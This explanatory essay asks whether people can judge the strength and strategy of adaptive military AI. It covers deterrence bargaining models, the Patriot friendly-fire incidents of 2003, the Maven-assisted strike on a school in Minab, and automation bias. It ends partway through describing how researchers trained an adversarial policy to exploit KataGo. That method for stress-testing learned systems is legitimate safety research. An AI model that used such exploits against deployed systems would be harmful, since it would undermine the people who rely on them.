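# Can people judge the strength and strategy of adaptive military AI?

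## What it means to judge a military AI system's strength and strategy

Armed forces have used automated weapons for decades. Naval mines, heat-seeking missiles and radar-hunting drones all react to a target without waiting for a person, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Newer weapons and command systems contain software that learned its behaviour from data or practice. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) reported that researchers still classed machine learning in weapons as experimental because it made them hard to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists fourteen deployed systems with AI or uncrewed functions, including the Lancet, a Russian drone that reportedly finds its own targets and crashes into them, and Project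 Maven, an American system that supports command and targeting.

Anyone who operates, buys or confronts a military AI system has to judge its strength and strategy. Strength is how well the system performs its task across a given range of opponents and conditions. Strategy is how its actions depend on the situation, including when it attacks, defends or waits.

### The argument of *The Age of AI*

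Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher argued in *The Age of AI* (2021) that people may be unable to reliably judge a military AI system's strength or strategy. They drew a comparison with the Cold War. American and Soviet negotiators could count warheads and launchers and check the count by surveillance, as Gardels recounts in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, but nobody can use satellites to count software.

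A passage in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* warns that even the powers that build or wield an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is", or what it will do in a given situation. Another passage adds that the system's logic "may be inscrutable" to an adversary, whose signals and feints may have no effect on it. In most cases, the three add, the system will also act faster than human thought. Schmidt drew the conclusion for nuclear strategy in remarks reported by NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear risk: "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward."

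This is several claims at once, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

- **The owner does not know how strong its system is.** Compare the owner's forecast with results against opponents and in conditions that the training left out.
- **The owner does not know what its system will do.** Ask the people who know it best to predict its next action, and count the misses.
- **A rival cannot work out its logic.** Let skilled opponents face it again and again and see whether they learn to anticipate it.
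- **Signals and feints have no effect on it.** Try to warn it off, and try to fool it.
- **It acts too fast for anyone to correct it.** Measure the time between its output and the irreversible act, and what people do with that time.

A system whose reasoning people can't follow may still be easy to fool. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the "brittleness" of learned software, whose performance can drop sharply when its surroundings change in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Some Go programs that beat champions also lose to a simple trick. So an adversary who understands nothing of a system's reasoning might still find a feint that works, perhaps an odd one.

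Kissinger and his co-authors reasoned from general features of the technology, and people still have to reason this way about nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that militaries are too early in bringing AI into the nuclear domain for anyone to assess its effect empirically.

### Who judges, and what they judge

An imaginary armed drone patrols a border and can fire without human approval. The operator is the soldier who supervises and can stop it. The owning state is the one that bought it, and the rival is on the other side of the border.

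| | Strength | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can it tell a lorry from a rocket launcher in tonight's fog? | Will it hold fire if a guard across the border fires a warning shot? |
| Owning state | Will drones that passed their trials in Europe work in a tropical forest? | Will a hundred of them, with orders to defend, chase an intruder over the border? |
| Rival | How many aircraft would a raid past the drones cost? | Would they shoot at a pilot who strays across by mistake? |

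These judges work from different evidence. The operator sees the system operate, often for only a few seconds at a time. The state that owns it holds the test records and, if its contract allows, the software. The rival has what it can observe from outside and the owner's statements, which it has good reason to doubt.

Someone can know a system's strength without knowing its strategy, or the reverse. A defence ministry could know that its software wins nine in ten simulated air battles without being able to predict how it will open the next one. A rival could learn that a drone shoots at everything that crosses a certain line, but not how often it hits.

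People can overestimate or underestimate a system's strength. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which a new technology first goes through a "hype period", when people think it is more effective than it is, and may later enter a "trust gap", when it has become better than people think. Hype encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In a trust gap, people don't use a tool that would help them. Horowitz calls it calibration when people's expectations match the technology's performance.

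### How reward produces a policy

Suppose engineers want software to fly a fighter aircraft against another fighter. They build a simulator and a policy, the learned rule that selects an action in each situation. In practice, the policy is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. Many times a second, it takes in the positions and speeds of both aircraft and outputs a movement of the controls.

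At the start, the numbers are random and the simulated aircraft flies aimlessly. When a fight ends, the simulator returns a score, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly, making actions that came before a win more likely in similar situations and actions that came before a loss less likely. After many fights, the policy wins often. Engineers call this reinforcement learning. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], the expected sum of the rewards r over the T steps of a fight.

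The engineers chose the score and the simulator but not the manoeuvres, so no document sets out the strategy. The E in the formula stands for an average over the fights that the simulator generates, so training improves performance against those opponents, with those sensors, in that weather. A system with a high average can still have a large exploitability, which is the amount it can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it.

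*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Centaur, software that the German company Helsing developed using reinforcement learning. Centaur has flown a Saab Gripen E fighter, with a person on board supervising, against a second Gripen flown by a human pilot. Helsing advertises that Centaur can acquire decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. A buyer learns from this how much Centaur can practise, but still has to ask which opponents it practises against.

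Other weapons are trained on example pictures, using the error on each picture in place of a reward. The makers of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, say that its target-recognition software learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this equals between four and nine hours of film or computer video, and they ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The developers presumably chose the frames with care, and what the frames showed matters more than how many there were. Readers cannot tell from the published figure how many kinds of vehicle the frames included, in what terrain, or under what camouflage.

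### Three meanings of "adaptive"

People call a military system adaptive when they mean quite different things, and the difference decides how long a judgement about it stays good.

In the weakest sense, an adaptive system is a fixed policy that responds to circumstances. A chess program responds to each of its opponent's moves, though nothing in the program changes during the game. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module of roughly this sort, which keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut the radio link, even if the target moves. The policy tested in such a module last month is the same one that will fly tomorrow, though conditions may have changed since the test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the decline in performance that can set in after deployment "drift."

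In a stronger sense, a system is adaptive if engineers update it between missions. They collect recordings from the field, retrain the policy and load the new version, which then stays fixed until the next update. Armies want systems that can be updated this way. The Australian Army Research Centre starts from the principle that the side that adapts more quickly gains the advantage in war, and applies it to how fast a force can modify its robots. But every update replaces the policy that people had come to know with a new one.

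In the strongest sense of "adaptive", the system learns during use, so its parameters change during a mission. Two drones that were identical when they left the factory could behave differently by the time they return. Their goals would normally stay as the designers set them, but their methods would change, and a test before launch covers only how the system behaves before those changes.

Public descriptions of fielded weapons suggest that most use fixed policies that engineers occasionally update, while learning during use remains an emerging capability. This conclusion is provisional because, as Wood and colleagues warn, militaries classify much of the detail of their newest designs. It still bears on the 2021 argument by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, who traced the owner's ignorance to AI being "dynamic and emergent". Most weapons now in service change between missions, when engineers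 update them, so the owner at least has the chance to test the result before the weapon is used again.

### Opacity

Whether testing is enough depends partly on opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a system produced a given output or action. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two forms. A system is opaque in practice when a person could understand it with enough skill and time but lacks one or the other. The policy may contain too many numbers for anyone to trace, or engineers may retrain it every few weeks, before reviewers have finished with the previous version. A system is opaque in principle when no user or developer can understand it. Wood and Rebera's examples include systems allowed to rewrite their own programs during a mission, after which nobody can establish for certain what code was running.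 They conclude that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

People can predict what a system will do without understanding why it does it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as separate demands on military AI. A gunner can predict a sealed device after watching it a thousand times in the same conditions. Generals have always had to anticipate human adversaries, who are opaque as well, and to the extent that they succeeded, it was because they had long experience of how people behave. Observers of a learned policy have little such experience, and each retraining may make what they have less useful.

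Opacity also does more harm in some uses than in others. Wood and Rebera imagine recognition software that flags an unarmed man as a threat for reasons nobody could have foreseen. If a guard has to decide how to respond, he looks at the video, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If the software is part of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, the same mistake may kill the man, and nobody can stop the weapon if it is out of radio range.

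### Why deterrence depends on estimates of power

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The rival judges this from its own estimate of what it would face. Kissinger's worry about AI starts with such estimates. As a Hoover Institution essay summarises it, states can keep an equilibrium only if they broadly agree on what makes up military power, and faulty assessments raise the risk of miscalculation and conflict.

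In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of how that happens. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome fighting would produce. Fearon set out to explain why they fail to.

In his illustration, two states dispute a prize worth $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give the winner the whole prize. If each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Many possible splits of the prize give both states more than $30, and both would be better off with any of these than with war.

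In general, let *p* be the probability that state A wins a war, and let *c*A and *c*B be the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of the prize. A will accept any share above *p* − *c*A, and B will agree to any share for A below *p* + *c*B. The gap between these limits, called the bargaining range, has width *c*A + *c*B, so there is always a deal both states will accept if they agree on *p*.

Now let them disagree. A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*. A demands at least *p* − *c*A and B demands at least *r* − *c*B. Those demands fit inside the prize only if

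*p* + *r* ≤ 1 + *c*A + *c*B.

With costs of $20 each, the two estimates can therefore add up to 1.4 before the last possible settlement disappears.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Sum of estimates | Least each will accept | What A can receive in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 60% | 1.2 | $40 | $40 to $60 |
| 70% | 1.4 | $50 | $50 only |
| 75% | 1.5 | $55 | no settlement |
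| 100% | 2.0 | $80 | no settlement |

Two states can both be somewhat overconfident and still reach a deal, because war is costly. If war cost each side only $5, the limit would fall from 1.4 to 1.1, and two states that each rated their chances at 56 per cent could not find a deal that both preferred to war. Weapons that reduce their owner's casualties could lower the cost of war and so lower the limit.

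Russia and Japan disagreed in this way before the war of 1904. Fearon notes that Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The difference came in large part from private information, meaning what a state knows about its own power or resolve and its rival does not. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe it if it had said so. States can gain by exaggerating their strength to win concessions, and sometimes by hiding it to keep a military advantage, so rivals discount what they say. Fearon argues that private information becomes a cause of war because of this incentive to mislead. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke accepts that these conditions are necessary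 for war but denies that they are sufficient. He thinks the outbreak of any particular war remains close to random. The inequality above shows whether a misjudgement raises or lowers the risk of war, but it cannot predict when a war will start.

### When the owner does not know either

Japan's leaders in 1904 knew their own army fairly well. Fearon's account assumes that somebody has the true information, even if they will not share it or nobody will believe them. According to the 2021 argument, nobody has that information.

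Suppose state A's new drones win 90 per cent of their simulated battles, and A takes this as its chance of winning a real war. State B, judging by older forces, gives itself a 60 per cent chance. The estimates add up to 150 per cent, and with war costing each side $20, no settlement would satisfy both. A then honestly opens all its records, which states rarely do. B reads them and asks whether the simulated enemy behaves like B's own forces. A does not know, so the disagreement remains even after full disclosure.

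The model requires only that the two estimates be compatible, so B could restore peace by accepting A's figure of 90 per cent, even though it is wrong. B would cut its own estimate to 10 per cent, A would demand $70, and B would settle for the rest. Ignorance deprives the two states of an agreed way to settle which estimate is right, which warhead counts provided in the Cold War. It also undermines a remedy that Fearon allows, the costly signal. A signal such as mobilisation is informative because a weaker state might not dare to send it. But a state that wrongly believes itself strong will send it in good faith, and its rival will learn only how confident it is.

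Under Fearon's strict definition, two rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so disagreement over how to read the same records reflects "bounded rationality", the limited ability of analysts to cope with a complex problem. Fearon found that entirely plausible but set it aside because he wanted to explain how fully rational states could fight. With learned weapons, bounded rationality may become the more important case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect policymakers who lack better insight to overestimate what these systems can do, for fear of investing too little, and even to look for conflicts in which to try them out. Work from OpenAI provides some evidence that policymakers lack this insight. When Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders, a central theme was "deep technical uncertainty". However, that uncertainty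 was about how AI will develop, so it tells us less about whether an air force understands the weapons it already has.

Ignorance might also make leaders careful. Horowitz raises this possibility alongside more alarming ones, suggesting that if AI makes outcomes riskier, decision-makers may hesitate over where to use it. He expects their choice to depend above all on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, because states that are sure of theirs have less reason to gamble. Fearon's model gives only limited support to the idea that ignorance makes leaders careful, because in it a leader who guesses at a 50 per cent chance of winning makes the same demands as one with good evidence for that figure. Ignorance restrains only leaders who dislike not knowing the odds, and during a period of hype a defence ministry may not realise that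 it does not know them.

The discussion so far concerns strength, but Horowitz's definition of strategic stability requires states to perceive a stable balance of intentions as well as capabilities. An owner's ignorance of its system's strategy affects the balance of intentions in a way that Fearon's equations leave out, because they assume that war begins when a leader chooses it. A government can sincerely promise that its border drones will fire only if attacked. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a system on such a patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and shoots back. The government would then have broken a promise it meant to keep, and the neighboring state would have to decide whether to believe the promise had been sincere.

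## Operators approving fast systems: Patriot in 2003, Maven in 2026

The soldier supervising the imaginary border drone can stop it from firing by mistake only if he realises the mistake in time. American air-defence crews had a similar job in the 2003 Iraq war, supervising Patriot, a ground-based missile system that tracks objects in the sky by radar and classifies them by computer. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules by hand and it didn't learn, so its record shows how speed and automation affect an operator's judgement even when a system isn't adaptive.

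Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army's research laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of the interception.

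### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The summary of the British board of inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), gives the sequence:

1. The second Tornado began its descent, following the published speeds and heights, and was just below 18,000 feet.
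2. Its flight path now matched the pattern that Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, weapons that home in on radars.
3. A Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. Their equipment sent the object a coded radio challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. No answer came.
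5. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both British airmen.

The crew broke no rules, since they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles and the Tornado had met all the computer's criteria for identifying one. The board criticised these criteria, which were very broad because they were meant to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. It thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

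There were several things the crew might have checked in that minute.

| Possible check | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| The encrypted identification code | The crew tried it, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its pilot and navigator didn't know about |
| The unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
| The wider air picture at battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
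| Whether the track would change course | Crews had learned to fire early |

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the board found that Patriot would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. The unencrypted code might not have helped, because the board thought the transponder had most likely lost power and, if so, it may have been unable to answer any challenge. But the crew had no reason to suspect any of this. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

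### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any further shots. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying past Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the findings of US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile. The command centre ordered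 a launch, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or had never known, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched on its own seeker, searched for a target and found the jet.

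These accounts disagree about where the false track came from and whether the officer meant to fire, but in both the crews believed a missile was coming. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found violations of launch procedures, which the public summary did not explain. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

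The published accounts don't record how long the crews had. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time even to ask the Air Force for permission to fire. An operator could have immediately checked the engagement mode, which determined what "ready" would do.

The second battery's report probably deserved much less weight than it got. The two batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and their crews had the same kind of training, so if one mistook an aircraft for a missile, the other was likely to make the same mistake. If their mistakes had been independent, and each battery had mistaken one aircraft in a thousand for a missile, both would have been wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million.

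### How rare mistakes produce mostly false alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered the two shootdowns in light of the amount of air traffic. In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

Suppose that a system recognises every real missile and mistakes a fraction *f* of friendly flights for missiles. It then raises 9 true alarms and 41,000 × *f* false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

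9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × *f*).

| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

A system that correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights would therefore be wrong in about four out of five alarms. A crew who knew only the 99.9 per cent figure would trust each alarm far too much.

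The last row matches the shots American crews fired, at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. It doesn't give the rate at which Patriot misclassified aircraft, because crews did not fire at everything the computer flagged. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, describes operators seeing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The calculation also counts each flight once, but the Board pointed out that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in 100,000 would still produce 20 false alarms.

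Firing can be reasonable even when an alarm is probably false. If an alarm has an 18 per cent chance of being true, a crew minimising expected loss should fire only if they consider ignoring a real missile more than about 4.6 times as harmful as shooting down a friendly aircraft (0.82 ÷ 0.18). A crew who think a missile is about to hit their own battery may well weigh the harms that way. The case for firing at the symbol the Tornado produced was weaker, because none of the 11 American engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile.

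### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one display and recommends lists of sites to attack. Unlike Patriot, it has machine-learning components, including Anthropic's language model Claude and vision software trained on drone footage.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled US forces to strike 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts exceed 170 dead.

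The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Air Force Times, it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, and it had its own website by the time of the strike. People familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an error on the target list, and the data was reportedly out of date. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others had missed the note and that the military's systems did not share information.

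These findings about the cause come from leaks. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

Sources disagree about the software's part in the strike. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes summarises them, said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor explains that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, but the base in Minab was a fixed site that the military had identified long before. Both accounts could be right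 if people left a wrong entry in a database and software passed it on.

Reports also conflict about Claude's role. According to The Decoder, it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. None of these reports says that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

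If the leaks are accurate, Maven may have worked as its makers intended. Tests of how well its vision software recognises vehicles would not have exposed the problem, which was an outdated record.

The time pressure also differed from Patriot's. The school was a fixed site that had been there for years, so nobody had to decide about it within a minute. The pressure came from the length of the target list and the decision to strike so much of it in one day. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than 90 seconds for each. Many people presumably shared the work, and they may have prepared much of it before the war. Still, Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the school before the strike.

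If 99 per cent of the entries on such a list were correct, ten of the 1,000 would be wrong. A Patriot crew facing the odds in the middle of the table would soon learn that alarms were often false. But someone reviewing this list would probably find few or no errors in the first few dozen entries, and might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to Keating. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence. Whether this helps depends on what evidence the new check uses. Software that compares a record with recent satellite images or public listings might have identified the school, but software that only rereads the same old file will repeat the mistake,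 as the second Patriot battery did.

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. They were concerned that as AI takes on more target identification, it leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Automation bias

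Before the war, the Army had done several things that encouraged automation bias. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that this bias leads operators to monitor the system less carefully and follow its recommendations without thinking. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

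Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but crew training never covered these results. After 1991 the Army gave crews less training and put less experienced people in charge of the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills operators needed to track aircraft. Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

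Hawley's explanation is plausible, but it rests on two accidents that his team investigated after the outcomes were known. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment comparing how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to different advice on the same task. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

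The participants were ordinary members of the public whose mistakes killed nobody, so the experiment can't show how often a Patriot crew would defer to the computer. It does suggest that brief training could make matters worse if it teaches people how to operate a system but not how it fails. Patriot crews had roughly that kind of training, though it covered Patriot rather than AI.

Even evidence of a high error rate may not make people careful. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to identify Hamas targets in Gaza. Army staff often approved the targets it identified as a formality, despite evidence that up to 10 per cent of them were wrong.

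### Mistakes without automation

Defenders of these systems can reply that people also make such mistakes without them. On 23 March 2003, the day the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at An Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators blamed communications problems and a changed battle plan, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on what they knew. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that two days later a British tank fired on another British tank outside Basra and killed two soldiers. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating in response to a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. But she thought that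 AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

Automation also saved lives in 2003. None of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged caused any damage, and the Defense Science Board judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. Hawley himself supports automatic operation against large missile attacks, which would overwhelm human operators.

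Comparing the error rates properly requires knowing how many decisions people made with and without automation, and how hard those decisions were. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined American strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. But the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted in its early years remains classified, so the software's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in the campaign.

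People would still make mistakes without the software. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one US Navy jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, and investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). But automation can spread a mistake further than a tank gunner who misidentifies one vehicle. Broad criteria in Patriot's computer applied to every battery that used them, and a database with an old entry can give the same wrong label to everyone who consults it.

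### What the operators could know

The Patriot crews could know that the sky was full of friendly aircraft and that Iraq was launching few missiles, but not that the Tornado's transponder had failed. They also lacked information that others in the military had, including the test results on misclassification. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, so an aircraft's failure to respond was weak evidence that it was hostile. The 2021 argument by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher concerns owners who do not know how well their system works, but here the owner knew a good deal and failed to tell the operators.

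To address some of these problems, the Army improved Patriot's radio links and identification software, as the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes. It also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

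Maven's users could have found the school on the internet. They could not easily have found the analyst's note if it was in a system that did not connect to theirs. A recommendation based on an old record may also look the same as one based on last week's images. Users could not have worked out from their own good results how many other entries were out of date, because a strike on a wrongly labelled building can look like a success until somebody reports who was inside. Palantir has changed the software since February, so even users who learned from the war how far to trust it now have to judge a different version.

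## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

In the board game Go, everyone can see straight away who won, which isn't true of an air campaign. The best Go programs have beaten champions for a decade, but their record gave no sign of a weakness that most beginners don't have.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Players capture a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. David Wu published KataGo, a free program, in 2019. Like the better-known AlphaZero, it learned by self-play, playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimated chance of winning. KataGo can then search, trying out continuations before it chooses a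 move. Programmers measure this search in visits, and with a few hundred visits per move KataGo plays better than any person.

### Elo ratings

Players and programmers usually express strength as an Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than the rating predicted and falls when the player does worse. If A and B have ratings *R*A and *R*B, then A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

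*E*A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A) ÷ 400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) rated a 2022 KataGo network at about 4,500 when it used 512 visits. The top human player at the time was rated 3,845, about 655 points lower, so that player's expected score against KataGo was 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(655 ÷ 400)), or about 0.02 (roughly two wins in a hundred games).

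Wang and colleagues reached the figure of 4,500 through a chain of comparisons with other programs, not from games against people. One of those programs had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This method is sound only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Elo ratings rest on the same assumption, because they give each player a single number.

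### Exploitability

A rating summarises results against whichever opponents a player happened to meet. That may be enough to predict how a drone will cope with fog, since fog doesn't study the drone. A military rival does, and will look for the tactics that work best against it. Exploitability measures the result of a perfect search for such tactics. For a fixed policy π it is

exploitability(π) = max over σ of *u*(σ, π) − *v*,

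where σ is any policy an opponent could use, *u*(σ, π) is that opponent's average result against π, and *v* is the value of the game, the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly.

Rock-paper-scissors, for example, can be scored as 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Perfect play gives both sides an average of 0, so *v* = 0. A tester might try three policies against a crowd who choose scissors 60 per cent of the time, rock 30 per cent and paper 10 per cent.

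| Policy | Average result against the crowd | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.5 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | +0.125 | 0.25 |
| Each a third of the time, at random | 0 | 0 |

"Always rock" has the best average but the worst result in the last column. It wins 60 games in 100 against this crowd and draws 30, a score of 75 per cent, which would give it a rating about 190 points above theirs. But it loses every game to anyone who always plays paper. The tester would never see this in the averages, because hardly anyone in the crowd plays paper.

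Anyone can work out the best reply to a strategy in rock-paper-scissors, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute the best reply to KataGo. Researchers can instead train an attacker and measure how often it wins. That win rate is only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, because a better attacker might win more often.

People had decent reasons to expect a low figure for KataGo. In idealised self-play, a program keeps finding and fixing its own weaknesses until none are left to exploit. Earlier research had also suggested that in games like Go, rock-paper-scissors patterns, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become less common as players improve.

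### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could feed positions to KataGo's network and read its output, but did not use the network's weights.

The attacker's network started out random and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first matched it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won more than half its games, they moved it to a later version. After it reached the strongest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. In each game, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves.

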